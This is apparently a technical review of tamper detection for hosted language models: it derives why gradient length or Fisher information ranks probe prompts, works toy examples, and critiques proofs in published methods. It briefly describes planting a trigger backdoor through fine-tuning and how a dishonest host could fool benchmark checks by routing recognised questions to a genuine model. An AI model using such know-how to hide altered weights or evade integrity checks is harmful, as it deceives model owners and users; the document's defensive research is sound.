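# Choosing test inputs by gradient to detect changes to a deployed model's weights

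## What is being checked, and why are ordinary test prompts not enough?

A large language model is a file of numbers, called weights or parameters, that determine how likely each possible next word is after any given text. Anyone who can edit the file can change the model's behaviour. Many owners do not run their models themselves. They upload the file to a cloud company, which serves the model through an API, an interface that takes in text and returns text. The owner then has much the same access as any other customer, and must work out from the model's replies to prompts whether the weights are still the ones they uploaded.

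Weight tampering is any unauthorised change to a deployed model's parameters. One way to detect it is to send the model probes, which are prompts picked in advance because small changes to the weights alter its answers to them. A set of probes stored with the original model's answers is called a tamper-detection fingerprint.

In *VerIDeep*, He, Zhang and Lee (2018) described the threat to image classifiers hosted in the cloud, using an early version of the sensitive-sample method they published in 2019. The owner keeps a correct copy of the model, but an attacker may alter the uploaded copy in transit or in storage, or the hosting company may replace it with a cheaper version. *ESF* (Bai, Hu and colleagues, 2025) and *RESF* (Hu, Bai and colleagues, 2025) apply this threat model to language models. Both add a trusted third party who stores and distributes the probes so that users can run the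 check too, and both allow for an adversary who tries to obtain the probes. Outside monitors have already observed undisclosed changes on commercial endpoints.

The standard way to check a file is with a hash, a short string computed from its contents that changes if even one bit does. An owner who could hash the weights loaded on the serving machine would know whether they had changed, but in practice the owner has to ask the provider for the hash or the file. As He and colleagues point out, a dishonest provider can return the original while serving something else. The hash would then be correct, but it wouldn't show which weights produced the replies that customers get. Special hardware can address this by signing a statement of what it has loaded, as Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) discuss in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, but the provider has to install it and agree to offer it.

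### From weights to a word

A toy model is enough to explain a few terms that recur throughout. Suppose its vocabulary has three tokens (words or pieces of words): "yes", "maybe" and "no".

A weight is a number that multiplies a signal inside the network: a weight of 2 turns an incoming 3 into 6. After many layers of such arithmetic the model produces one raw score per token, the logit. Say the logits are 2, 1 and 0. The softmax function turns logits $z_i$ into probabilities that sum to one,

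$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}},$$

which at $T = 1$ gives 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. $T$ is the temperature, a setting that sharpens or flattens the distribution. At $T = 0.5$ "yes" rises to 0.87, and close to zero it comes out every time. Top-k sampling discards all but the $k$ likeliest tokens before drawing one; with $k = 2$, "no" disappears and the other two share its probability, 0.73 to 0.27. Because the serving software draws tokens at random, an untouched model can give different answers to the same prompt. One unexpected reply is therefore weak evidence unless the original could hardly have produced it.

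Entropy, $H = -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i$, measures how spread out the distribution is. It is 0.83 here, compared with 0 when one token has all the probability and 1.10 when three tokens are equally likely. Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, $\sum_i p_i \ln (p_i/q_i)$, measures how much a second distribution $q$ differs from the first. If someone tampers with the toy model and the logits become 1.8, 1.2 and 0, the probabilities change to 0.58, 0.32 and 0.10. The KL divergence is then about 0.015, but "Yes" is still the most likely token, so a person who looks only at the top answer sees no change.

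The parameter gradient is the rate at which the output changes as each weight changes, with the input held fixed. Suppose the output is the weight times the input, $w \cdot x$. At $x = 3$, the derivative with respect to the weight is 3, so raising the weight by 0.01 raises the output by 0.03. At $x = 30$, the same change raises the output by 0.3, so 30 is the better probe.

A tamper check needs the parameter gradient, which measures how sensitive the model's answer is to a change in its weights. Adversarial examples, which are inputs nudged slightly so that a model errs, use the gradient with respect to the input instead. That gradient holds the weights fixed and measures how the answer responds to a change in the input. In the toy case, it equals 2 whatever $x$ is.

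### What can happen to the weights

Fine-tuning is further training on new examples. In full fine-tuning, every weight can change. A variant that requires less computation freezes most of the network and trains only the last layers; Bai and colleagues train the final three. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) leaves the original weight matrices unchanged and adds a correction built from much smaller trained matrices. The changes being tested are light, since both language-model teams make a single pass over 5,000 examples from Alpaca, a public set of instructions and answers.

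A backdoor is a hidden rule that makes the model misbehave when a chosen trigger appears in the input. To plant one, Bai and colleagues put a trigger in 500 of the 5,000 training examples and train the model to give a specific wrong output whenever the trigger appears. Any of the three kinds of fine-tuning can add a backdoor.

Quantization stores each weight in fewer bits, typically 8 or 4 instead of 16, which rounds nearly all the weights slightly. It cuts memory use by half or three quarters. Replacement, in which the provider serves a different model, saves even more. For example, the provider might serve a model with half a billion parameters under the name of a seven-billion-parameter model from the same family.

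A model's outputs can change even when its weights don't. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne et al., 2026) lists edits to the system prompt (the standing instructions placed before the user's text), different graphics processors, compiler settings and requests routed to a misconfigured server. From outside, these can look just like tampering. A query-based check can show that the service no longer behaves like the reference model, but the owner still has to find out why.

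### Why the benchmark score barely moves

Running a benchmark (a fixed set of questions with known answers) and comparing the score with the original model's will usually miss a backdoor, because the altered model agrees with the original on normal inputs and the owner has no way of guessing the trigger. He et al. give the example of a face-recognition model that identifies everyone correctly until somebody puts on a particular pair of glasses.

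Compression involves no hidden trigger, but it often changes benchmark scores very little. When Cai and colleagues compared models with 8-bit copies, Llama-3-70B's score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, fell from 78.17% to 77.84%, and Qwen2-72B's fell from 82.17% to 81.99%. In *"Give Me BF16 or Give Me Death"?* (2024), quantized Llama-3.1 models kept about 99% of the original's average score on a harder set of benchmarks, and none kept less than 96%. But the small Llama-3-8B dropped from 20.4% to 15.2% on competition mathematics in the tests by Cai and colleagues. *Towards Green AI* (2026) reports that good 8-bit methods lose little accuracy, while several 4-bit methods lose a lot on most tasks. One of these is a format from bitsandbytes, the library both tamper-detection teams use for their compressed copies. So a quantized model will probably pass its benchmarks at 8 bits, but at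 4 bits the result depends on the method.

A test score is an average, so it can stay steady while many individual answers change. Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024) found in *Accuracy is Not All You Need* that six quantization schemes changed accuracy by at most 2%, while up to 13.6% of answers switched between right and wrong. Gains and losses roughly cancelled for two reasons. Rounding the weights changes wrong answers more often than right ones, because the model's first choice tends to lead only narrowly when it is wrong. With one 4-bit scheme, for example, Llama-2-70B changed 5% of its correct MMLU answers and 13% of its incorrect ones. And in a four-option test, at least a third or so of the changed wrong answers become correct.

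Felicio (2026), in *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*, measured how often the likeliest next token changed in 802 compressed or perturbed copies of 19 models. The share of positions where it changed was close to the total variation between the copy and the original, which is half the summed absolute difference between their probabilities (0.08 in the toy example). The median ratio of that share to the total variation was 1.05. If a copy differs from the original by an average total variation of 0.02, roughly one next-token choice in fifty changes. An owner who sends a handful of everyday prompts and compares only the first token of each reply will most likely see no difference.

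In direct tests, inputs that weren't designed to detect changes usually missed them. Gao, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Fragile Model Watermark for integrity protection*, planted backdoors in three image classifiers and tested them with ordinary validation images. An image revealed the change between 0% and 3.2% of the time, whereas purpose-built pairs of images did so more than 92% of the time. Hu and colleagues applied their own statistical test to a backdoored half-billion-parameter language model, using single unoptimised prompts with up to 100 queries each. They detected full fine-tuning in 24% of trials and LoRA in 14%. Optimised probes raised those rates to 89% and 42%.

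Ordinary questions can detect changes to a model if the verifier compares accuracy on each question instead of total accuracy. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) repeatedly asked 100 algebra questions from MMLU and measured how far the accuracy on each one had shifted. Across 290 altered models, this separated changed from unchanged copies with an AUC of 0.88, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Their own method, which reads the probabilities of a single output token, reached 0.92. The benchmark approach used about 210,000 input tokens per test, compared with 28 for the single-token method. It also became reliable only when about 6% of the weights had been deleted, while the single-token method needed only 0.1%. Missing small changes is a more serious drawback than the cost, because hourly sampling with the benchmark would cost $332 a year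 at the prices they used, which an owner watching one endpoint could easily afford.

If a tester compared the full text of replies and treated any mismatch as tampering, honest hosts would be falsely accused. Cai and colleagues sent 100 everyday queries to several hosts of two open models, with random sampling switched off, and the outputs never exactly matched those of a local copy, probably because of differences in hardware and serving software. A dishonest host could also defeat a test based on public benchmarks by recognising the questions and passing them to a genuine copy of the model.

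### Who sees what

A person checking a model may have one of three levels of access. White-box access means they can see the weights, as an owner can on their own machine. Grey-box access means they can see the replies and the log-probabilities, which are the logarithms of the token probabilities. For example, if "yes" has a probability of 0.67, its log-probability is about −0.40. Black-box access means they can see only the reply text. In 2025, Chauvin and colleagues found that only 23% of the reachable endpoints on OpenRouter, a gateway to many hosting companies, returned log-probabilities, and then only for the top 5 to 20 tokens.

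Most gradient methods need white-box access to make the probes but only black-box access to use them. The owner makes the probes from the original model, because computing a parameter gradient requires the parameters, and records the model's answers. Later the owner, or a user who has obtained probes from the third party, sends them to the hosted copy. A customer of somebody else's closed model cannot make probes this way, and needs either the owner's cooperation or a method that finds useful probes through queries alone, such as the one from Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues.

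### Fingerprints that must break and fingerprints that must last

Most of the literature on model fingerprints aims to prove ownership rather than detect tampering. If a company steals a model, fine-tunes it and sells it as its own, the original developer wants a signature that survives the fine-tuning. *Copyright Protection for Large Language Models* (Xu, Yue et al., 2025) therefore lists robustness to fine-tuning, pruning (deleting weights) and merging with other models among the core requirements. The fingerprint in *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (Tang, Wu et al., 2026) is designed to survive all of these and quantization. This durability is a defect in tamper detection, where the owner needs the recorded answers to stop matching when a host quietly fine-tunes the model. A signature that survived the fine-tuning would make the altered copy appear genuine.

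Fragile watermarks are also meant to detect tampering. In the strict sense, a fragile watermark is a pattern that the owner writes into the weights before release and that any later edit destroys. Hu and colleagues object that this alters the model the owner wants to protect and often lowers its performance. Probes leave the model unchanged. Many watermarking schemes also require the verifier to read the weights, which makes remote checking difficult, a problem that *Neural network fragile watermarking with no model performance degradation* (2022) raises.

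A method's name is a poor guide to whether it modifies the weights. Gao, Cheng and Yin (2024), in *A Survey of Fragile Model Watermarking*, use "watermarking" for both families, including the sensitive-sample method. *Decision-based iterative fragile watermarking for model integrity verification* (2023) describes a procedure that modifies only the input samples, yet Hu and colleagues cite it as an example of embedding a pattern in the parameters.

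## Why does a gradient show which inputs will reveal a weight change?

In the one-weight model $w \cdot x$, the larger input was the better probe. A language model has billions of weights, and the owner does not know which ones somebody might change, or in which direction. Ranking prompts by the length of their parameter gradient still works if the change is equally likely to point in any direction and the verifier can read the output exactly. Neither condition fully holds in practice, and dropping either one leads to a different score for ranking prompts.

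### The first-order estimate

Let $W$ be the list of all $d$ weights and $f(W, x)$ the model's output at prompt $x$. The output can be the logits, the token probabilities or a single number, such as the entropy that Hu and colleagues differentiate. If somebody changes the weights from $W$ to $W + \Delta$, a Taylor expansion gives

$$f(W + \Delta, x) = f(W, x) + J\Delta + R.$$

$J$ is the Jacobian, a table with one row for each output and one column for each weight. Each entry is the rate at which that output changes with that weight, so each row is a parameter gradient. $R$ is the remainder. Halving $\Delta$ halves $J\Delta$ but cuts $R$ to about a quarter, so if $\Delta$ is small enough, the output changes by about $J\Delta$.

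With only one output, the Jacobian is a single gradient $g$, and the movement is

$$g \cdot \Delta = \|g\|\,\|\Delta\|\cos\theta,$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between the gradient and the change. The owner can compute $\|g\|$ for every candidate prompt. The length of the change, $\|\Delta\|$, is unknown, but it is the same for all prompts and so does not affect their order. The difficulty is the angle, which differs from prompt to prompt and which nobody can compute without knowing $\Delta$.

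Averaging removes the angle. Suppose $\Delta$ has length $\rho$ and is equally likely to point in any direction of the $d$-dimensional space of weights. Its squared coordinates add up to $\rho^2$, so by symmetry each of them averages $\rho^2/d$. The product of two different coordinates averages zero, because it is as likely to be positive as negative. When we expand $(g \cdot \Delta)^2$ and take the average, only the squared terms remain, and they come to $\|g\|^2\rho^2/d$. Adding up the rows of $J$ gives

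$$\mathbb{E}\,\|J\Delta\|^2 = \frac{\rho^2}{d}\,\|J\|_F^2.$$

$\|J\|_F$ is the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of $J$'s squared entries. Since $\rho$ and $d$ are the same for every prompt, the prompt with the largest $\|J\|_F$ has the largest expected squared movement. This justifies using gradient length as a sensitivity score.

The ranking holds only on average, so even a high-scoring probe can miss a particular change. When $d$ is large, the movement of a single output follows a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation $\rho\|g\|/\sqrt{d}$. About 8% of random changes move the output by less than a tenth of this standard deviation. If two prompts have perpendicular gradients, one twice as long as the other, the output of the prompt with the longer gradient moves further in only about 70% of random changes.

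### A random change and an aligned one

A weight change of length $\rho$ moves a single output most when it points along the gradient $g$, in which case the output moves by $\rho\|g\|$. A change in a random direction typically moves it by only $\rho\|g\|/\sqrt{d}$, where $d$ is the number of weights, because in a space with many dimensions nearly every direction is almost perpendicular to the gradient. For 7 billion weights, $\sqrt{d}$ is about 84,000, so a random change has to be about 84,000 times as long as an aligned one to have the same typical effect.

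With several outputs, the largest possible movement is $\rho$ times the largest singular value of $J$, which is the most that $J$ can stretch a vector of length one. An owner worried about the most disruptive change of a given size would rank prompts by this singular value. The Frobenius norm is the right choice for an average over all directions.

In *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) moved the weights of Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen-2.5-7B and an 8-billion-parameter Mistral model in a random direction. They then moved the weights the same distances in a direction optimised to do as much damage as possible. At each step they tested the models on general knowledge, mathematics, coding and safety. Random movement barely changed the scores up to a certain distance, after which the models lost all their abilities. In the optimised direction,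 every score collapsed at the smallest step they tried.

These models tolerated large random changes to their weights. For Qwen2.5-7B on the safety test, Chen and colleagues established with 99% confidence that more than 90% of random directions leave the score unchanged when the noise added to each weight has a standard deviation of 0.01. Within the range of noise that left the score unchanged, the generated sentences often changed even though the final answers stayed correct. A random change can therefore leave a benchmark score the same and still alter the text that a verifier receives.

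### Adding the noise of sampling

A black-box verifier sees only sampled tokens, not $J\Delta$, so the useful quantity is KL divergence, which measures how easily a sample of tokens can distinguish the altered distribution from the original.

Let $p_i$ be the original probability of token $i$ and $\delta_i$ the amount by which tampering changes it. For small changes, expanding the logarithm gives

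$$\mathrm{KL} = -\sum_i p_i \ln\left(1 + \frac{\delta_i}{p_i}\right) \approx -\sum_i \delta_i + \frac{1}{2}\sum_i \frac{\delta_i^2}{p_i}.$$

The first sum is zero because both sets of probabilities add up to one. That leaves half the sum of $\delta_i^2/p_i$. For the tampered three-token model, this formula gives 0.017, and the exact divergence is 0.015.

Now let $J$ be the Jacobian of the probabilities, so that $\delta \approx J\Delta$. The divergence becomes

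$$\mathrm{KL} \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,\Delta^{\top} F \Delta, \qquad F = J^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}J.$$

$F$ is the Fisher information matrix, which measures how much information one sampled token gives about a small change in the weights. $\Sigma$ is the covariance of the sampled output when nothing has changed, with $p_i(1-p_i)$ on the diagonal and $-p_ip_j$ elsewhere. Both $J$ and $\Sigma$ leave out one token because the other tokens' probabilities determine its probability.

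The quantity $\Delta^{\top}F\Delta$ has a simpler form in terms of logits. At temperature $T$, it is the variance of the logit changes, weighted by the token probabilities and divided by $T^2$. This follows from a lemma in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* by Chauvin and colleagues. In the three-token model, the logits change by −0.2, 0.2 and 0. Their weighted variance is 0.029, and half of that is again about 0.015.

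The variance form shows two ways a weight change can move the logits and still stay hidden. If every logit rises by the same amount, the variance is zero and the probabilities do not change. If one token already has nearly all the probability, the variance is close to zero even when that token's logit changes a lot. A prompt that the model answers very confidently can therefore have a large logit gradient and still be a poor probe.

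For changes in random directions, the expected value of $\Delta^{\top}F\Delta$ is $(\rho^2/d)\,\mathrm{tr}\,F$, where the trace, $\mathrm{tr}$, is the sum of the diagonal entries. A black-box verifier should therefore rank prompts by $\mathrm{tr}\,F$ and not by $\|J\|_F$. If the change affects only the output layer, the trace has a short formula. This layer multiplies the model's last internal vector, $r$, by a matrix and adds one constant per token to produce the logits. At $T = 1$, algebra from a proof by Chauvin and colleagues gives

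$$\mathrm{tr}\,F = \left(\|r\|^2 + 1\right)\left(1 - \sum_i p_i^2\right).$$

Prior work applies this formula to tied tokens, but it holds for any distribution. A good probe makes both of the formula's factors large. The first is large when the internal vector is long, and the second is large when the model is unsure which token to produce.

### The best possible test

How well could any test do with a given prompt? Chauvin and colleagues answer this for a verifier who sends the same prompt $n$ times and looks at the first token of each reply. They write the change as $\Delta = \epsilon h$, where $h$ is a direction of length one and $\epsilon$ is the size. They fix the false-positive rate at $\alpha$ and let $n$ grow while $\epsilon$ shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$. If the change stayed the same size, a large enough sample would always reveal it, and the comparison between prompts would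 be lost. The rate at which the best test misses the change then approaches

$$\Phi\left(Q_\alpha - \sqrt{n}\,\epsilon\,\mathrm{SNR}(h)\right), \qquad \mathrm{SNR}^2(h) = h^{\top}J^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}J\,h.$$

$\Phi(x)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $x$, and $Q_\alpha$ is the value that such a variable exceeds with probability $\alpha$, which is 1.645 for 5%. SNR stands for signal-to-noise ratio. Its square is $h^{\top}Fh$, the Fisher information in the direction of the change. (In the original paper the letter $F$ stands for the covariance matrix, called $\Sigma$ here.)

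The proof starts from the Neyman–Pearson lemma, by which the best way to choose between two known distributions is to compare the probabilities they assign to the observed replies. For each reply, the verifier takes the logarithm of the ratio of its probability under the altered model to its probability under the original, then adds up these logarithms. With many replies, the total follows a bell curve. Let $m = \sqrt{n}\,\epsilon\,\mathrm{SNR}(h)$. The curve is centred at $-m^2/2$ if the model is unaltered and at $+m^2/2$ if it is altered, with a standard deviation of $m$ in both cases. The two centres are therefore $m$ standard deviations apart, and for a given false-positive rate the miss rate depends only on $m$.

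To keep both the false-positive rate and the miss rate at 5%, $m$ has to be about 3.29. Since $m^2$ is roughly $2n$ times the KL divergence, the number of replies a verifier needs, $n$, is about 5.4 divided by the divergence. For the three-token model, which has a divergence of 0.015, $n$ is about 350.

The signal is $Jh$, the rate at which the token probabilities change as the weights move in direction $h$, and the noise is $\Sigma$, the random variation in the sampled tokens. Multiplying by $\Sigma^{-1}$ gives more weight to changes where this variation is small. A rise of 0.001 in a token's probability contributes fifty times as much when the original probability is 0.01 as when it is 0.5, because the frequency of a rare token varies less from sample to sample.

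The theorem gives an upper limit on performance. A real verifier will usually fall short of it because the optimal test compares the original distribution with one specific altered distribution, which the verifier does not know in advance. The analysis assumes that replies are independent and that the change is small. It covers only the first token, since later tokens depend on the ones before them.

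### A two-token example

A model with two tokens and two weights, $w = (2, 1)$, is small enough to check by hand. The model turns each prompt into a pair of numbers, $r$, and the first token's logit exceeds the second's by $w \cdot r$. At $T = 1$, the first token has probability $p = 1/(1 + e^{-w \cdot r})$. The gradient of the logit gap with respect to the weights is $r$, the gradient of the probability is $p(1-p)\,r$, and the trace of the Fisher information is $p(1-p)\|r\|^2$.

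| | Prompt A | Prompt B | Prompt C |
|---|---|---|---|
| $r$ | (1, −2) | (3, 0) | (1, 0) |
| Logit gap, $w \cdot r$ | 0 | 6 | 2 |
| Probability of the first token | 0.50 | 0.998 | 0.88 |
| Length of the logit gradient | 2.24 | 3 | 1 |
| Length of the probability gradient | 0.56 | 0.007 | 0.105 |
| Fisher information (trace) | 1.25 | 0.022 | 0.105 |
| Fisher information along $w$, $w^{\top}Fw$ | 0 | 0.089 | 0.42 |

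B is the best probe by the length of the logit gradient, followed by A and C, but Fisher information ranks A first, then C, then B. B drops to last because its answer is almost certain. The model gives the first token 99.8% of the time, so even a sizeable change in the logit gap hardly affects the replies. B also has little noise, but its signal is smaller still, because the squared signal contains the factor $p(1-p)$ twice and the noise variance contains it only once.

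For a weight change of length 0.1 whose squared effect equals the average over all directions, the best test needs about 1,700 replies to prompt A, 21,000 to prompt C and 98,000 to prompt B to keep both error rates at 5%. Prompt A is a near-tied input (here the tie is exact), and the advantage of such inputs grows without limit as the temperature approaches zero.

B would still be the best choice for a grey-box verifier. This verifier can get the logit gap without sampling noise by subtracting one log-probability from the other, and a random weight change moves the gap furthest at B. The right score therefore depends on the access level as well as on the model.

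Now suppose the tampering multiplies both weights by 1.1, a change along $w$. The new weights are (2.2, 1.1), and A's logit gap is still $2.2 - 2.2 = 0$, so no number of replies to prompt A can reveal the change. The probability of the first token rises from 0.881 to 0.900 at prompt C and from 0.9975 to 0.9986 at B. C is now the best probe, although A had by far the highest Fisher information on average.

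By contrast, raising only the second weight, from 1 to 1.1, lowers A's probability from 0.50 to 0.45. The probabilities for B and C don't change, because both inputs have a second coordinate of zero.

Chauvin and colleagues note that if the direction of a change comes from a continuous random distribution, the probability that it has exactly no effect on a tied input is zero. That is correct, but the effect can still be very small. The argument also does not apply to an operation such as rescaling, which changes the weights in one particular direction.

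### When the likely changes are known

An owner who has some idea of how the weights might change can do better than assume a random direction. The derivation is the same up to the last step. For any random change that averages zero,

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|J\Delta\|^2 = \mathrm{tr}\left(J C J^{\top}\right),$$

where $C$ is the covariance matrix of the changes. It records how much each weight tends to move and which weights tend to move together. If $C$ is $\rho^2/d$ times the identity matrix, the formula reduces to the plain gradient length. If the likely changes share an average $\mu$, as they might when everyone fine-tunes a model to follow instructions, the score gains a further term, $\|J\mu\|^2$. A black-box verifier would use $\mathrm{tr}(FC)$ instead, with $\mu^{\top}F\mu$ as the extra term.

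For 7 billion weights, $C$ would have about $5 \times 10^{19}$ entries, far too many to store. The owner can instead make altered copies of the model, subtract the original weights from each to get examples of $\Delta$, and average $\|J\Delta\|^2$ over the examples. This average includes the effect of any shared drift. However, the examples may not resemble what an intruder actually does, and a probe chosen for one kind of change can miss another, as prompts A and C show.

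Some kinds of real tampering depart further from a random direction than others. For example, if someone trained only the last three layers and the changes within them were random, the right score for an input would be the length of the gradient for those layers alone.

With LoRA, each correction is the product of two thin matrices, which restricts the possible changes. This restriction alone does not invalidate the plain gradient length. If the entries of both matrices were independent random numbers with mean zero, the expected squared movement would be the same as for a random full-sized change of the same average squared length, although individual results would vary more. The restriction matters less than the fact that training does not choose the entries at random.

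Kaushik, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) give evidence in *The Universal Weight Subspace Hypothesis* that these choices are far from random. They collected 500 LoRA corrections for Mistral-7B, each trained on a different task, and looked for directions shared by the corresponding matrices. In every layer, 16 or fewer directions contained most of the information. Corrections rebuilt from those directions still performed well, including on tasks left out of the analysis, while those rebuilt from the remaining directions did much worse.

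This result shows that $C$ is very unlike a multiple of the identity. It does not mean that all 500 changes lie in a 16-dimensional space, because these are directions within each layer's matrices, not within the full list of weights. The same paper reports a similar concentration in 50 versions of LLaMA3-8B, but this is weaker evidence about tampering because the method subtracts only an average for each row or column. That leaves most of the shared pretrained matrix in place, so versions of the same model would look alike however each owner had fine-tuned them.

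The theoretical part of the paper explains why fine-tuning is not random. Kaushik and colleagues consider models that stay close enough to their starting weights for the first-order estimate to hold. In such a model, ordinary gradient training without weight decay (a rule that shrinks weights towards zero) can move the weights only along combinations of parameter gradients. With a single output, the total change is a weighted sum of the gradients at the training examples:

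$$\Delta = \sum_k c_k\, g(x_k), \qquad g(x) \cdot \Delta = \sum_k c_k\, g(x) \cdot g(x_k).$$

A probe $x$ therefore responds to fine-tuning to the extent that its gradient overlaps with the gradients of the training examples. A large gradient helps only if it points in a relevant direction. The same work also shows that in this setting the covariance of the models' outputs follows from the covariance of their weights, as in $JCJ^{\top}$.

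Chen and colleagues provide direct evidence on fine-tuning. They tested three directions produced by training Qwen2.5-7B, rescaled to the same length as their random ones. The first led to the developer's long-context version of the model, whose training data they treat as similar to the original, and it behaved much like a random direction. The second came from one pass over Alpaca, and the model lost its abilities sooner along it than along a random direction. The third came from ten steps of training on harmful requests, and moving along it quickly destroyed the model's safety behaviour but left its mathematics, coding and general knowledge intact.

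The Alpaca result is the most relevant, because Bai and colleagues fine-tune the same model on examples from the same dataset. It suggests the random-direction assumption is wrong for the fine-tuning that Bai and colleagues test. This error may help the verifier, since a change with a larger effect for its length is probably easier to detect. But Chen and colleagues measured benchmark scores, not the movement of individual tokens, so their results do not show whether gradient length still ranks probes in the right order.

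Quantization is harder to judge. Rounding to a grid with spacing $s$ produces errors between $-s/2$ and $s/2$. If these errors were independent and evenly spread over that range, each weight's squared error would average $s^2/12$. Quantizers usually choose a separate spacing for each row or block of weights, so the right score would multiply each weight's squared gradient by its squared spacing before summing. The plain gradient length would be correct only if every spacing were the same.

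Whether rounding errors in language models behave independently is an open question, and Bai and colleagues do not examine the direction of the errors in their quantized copies. An owner who knows the quantizer does not need to answer this question. Rounding is usually deterministic, so the owner can quantize a private copy and subtract the original weights to get the exact $\Delta$. The owner can then run both models to see which prompts distinguish them, without assuming random directions or using a first-order approximation.

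### Two published derivations

He, Zhang and Lee first made this argument for image classifiers in *Sensitive-Sample Fingerprinting of Deep Neural Networks* (2019). They look for the input at which the outputs of the original and altered models differ most, and apply the same Taylor expansion. For a single output with gradient $g$, the squared change in the output is about $(g \cdot \Delta)^2$. They assume no prior knowledge of how the adversary changes the model, and state that this quantity is proportional to $\|g\|^2$.

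The two quantities are proportional only if the squared cosine of the angle between gradient and change is the same for every input, which is generally false for any one change. In the two-token example, a change along $w$ moves the logit gap by 0 at prompt A and by a positive amount at prompt C, although A has the longer gradient. If every direction of change is equally likely, the squared cosine averages $1/d$ for every input, so the two quantities are proportional on average. He et al. need this assumption but do not state it.

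Assuming that all directions of weight change are equally likely is a reasonable default, but it needs evidence like any other assumption about tampering. Having no knowledge of the change doesn't provide that evidence. The assumption also depends on how the network represents its function. In a network that uses the common ReLU activation, which replaces negative numbers with zero, multiplying one layer's weights and biases by ten and dividing the next layer's weights by ten leaves every output unchanged. But it makes the gradients for the multiplied parameters ten times shorter and those for the divided weights ten times longer, which can change how the candidate inputs rank.

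Bai and colleagues do state the assumption for language models. Their Proposition 4.5 concerns a random change with mean zero and covariance $(\rho^2/d)I$, where $I$ is the identity matrix. It claims that the expected shift in the probabilities of the $K$ likeliest tokens is at least a positive constant times $\|J\|_F$, where $J$ is now the Jacobian of the logits. The proof contains a step that runs the wrong way. It uses the inequality

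$$\|J\Delta\| \ge \|J\|_F\,\|\Delta\|,$$

whereas the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

$$\|J\Delta\| \le \|J\|_F\,\|\Delta\|.$$

Prompt A is a counterexample. Its gradient is $(1, -2)$, and for the change $\Delta = (2, 1)$ the left side is 0, while $\|J\|_F\|\Delta\|$ is $\sqrt{5} \times \sqrt{5} = 5$. It is still a counterexample when the change is smaller. With $\Delta = (0.02, 0.01)$, the two sides are 0 and 0.05.

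The expectation derived earlier corrects this step. The root-mean-square movement of the logits equals $(\rho/\sqrt{d})\|J\|_F$, apart from the Taylor remainder. For the two distributions that Bai and colleagues name, Gaussian noise and a uniformly random direction of fixed length, the mean movement is at least 0.8 times this value. Their final result also contains the factor $\rho/\sqrt{d}$, but it does not follow from their inequality. Averaging that inequality over changes of length $\rho$ would give a factor of $\rho$, which is too large by a factor of $\sqrt{d}$.

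The second problem is in the step from logits to probabilities. According to the proof, the probabilities must move by at least some constant times the movement of the logits, because softmax is locally Lipschitz. But a Lipschitz condition sets only an upper limit on how far the probabilities move, so it does not guarantee that they move at all. The proposition itself refers to an inverse condition that ignores equal shifts of all the logits, which leave the probabilities unchanged, but the constant still depends on the prompt. In the two-token example, a small change in the logit gap moves the probability about 100 times as far at A as at B. The step to the top $K$ tokens has a similar problem, since a change that only moves probability among less likely tokens does not affect the top $K$.

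The proof also relies on $\Delta$ being small, on the grounds that attackers want their tampering to go unnoticed. But large changes can also go unnoticed. Chen and colleagues made large random changes without affecting benchmark scores.

With the first step repaired, the argument supports ranking prompts by gradient length when the verifier can read the logits and the weight change is small and random. A verifier who sees only sampled tokens needs the Fisher information instead, because a constant that varies a hundredfold between prompts can reverse their order, as it does for A and B. The probes may still work in practice, but the proposition is not a substitute for testing them on altered models.

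## How is the score computed and turned into prompts?

To rank prompts by gradient, an owner needs a way to compute the score for a model with billions of weights, and prompts worth scoring. Most published methods make those prompts by starting from an arbitrary input and changing it step by step to raise the score.

### Sensitive samples for image classifiers

He et al. were the first to build probes this way. They search for the image with the largest $\|J\|_F^2$. Every pixel must stay within a valid range, such as 0 to 255. The image must also stay within a small distance of an ordinary photograph, so that a host cannot tell it from normal traffic.

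The search starts from the photograph and uses projected gradient ascent. At each step, the program computes the squared length of each output's parameter gradient, adds these up over all the outputs, and shifts the pixels slightly in the direction that increases the total. It then resets any pixel outside the valid range to the nearest allowed value. The search stops after 1,000 steps, or earlier if the image has moved too far from the original.

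He and colleagues differentiate only with respect to the last layer's weights. They argue that every existing attack has to change that layer and that the output is most sensitive to it. Making a probe takes 3.2 seconds on one consumer graphics card.

When they ran the search on a face-recognition model, the sensitivity started low and climbed steeply as visible artefacts appeared in the picture. They conclude that unmodified images make poor probes. An owner who sees only the top label needs very few optimised images. Three kept the miss rate at or below 0.01% for a hidden trigger in the face recogniser and for two kinds of data poisoning in a traffic-sign classifier. A compressed model was harder to detect, and took eight images to bring the miss rate down to 0.04%. For a miss rate of one in 100 million against one of the poisoning attacks, the owner would need 309 ordinary images or 3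 optimised ones. (These figures include a step that picks images to complement one another.) There were no false alarms, because an unaltered classifier always gives the same label to the same image.

The search is harder for language models because a token can only be swapped for another token, whereas a pixel can change by a tiny amount. Language models also have more outputs. Qwen2.5 has about 150,000, one for each token in its vocabulary, while a classifier has at most a few thousand.

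### Why raising the score takes second derivatives

The score is itself built from a derivative. To raise it, the program needs to know how that derivative changes with the input. For a single output with parameter gradient $g$,

$$\nabla_x\,\tfrac{1}{2}\|g\|^2 = M^{\top} g, \qquad M = \frac{\partial g}{\partial x}.$$

Each entry of $M$ is a second derivative with respect to one weight and one input coordinate. In the one-weight model $w \cdot x$, the gradient $g$ is $x$ and $M$ is 1, so the search moves $x$ further from zero.

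For a 20-token prompt to Qwen2.5-7B, which represents each token as a vector of 3,584 numbers, $M$ would have about $5 \times 10^{14}$ entries. The software doesn't have to store $M$, because it can compute the product $M^{\top}g$ directly. Backpropagation finds gradients by working backwards through a network, and the software runs it a second time through the calculation of the first gradient. This takes longer than computing an ordinary gradient, and the software has to keep the intermediate results of the first pass in memory.

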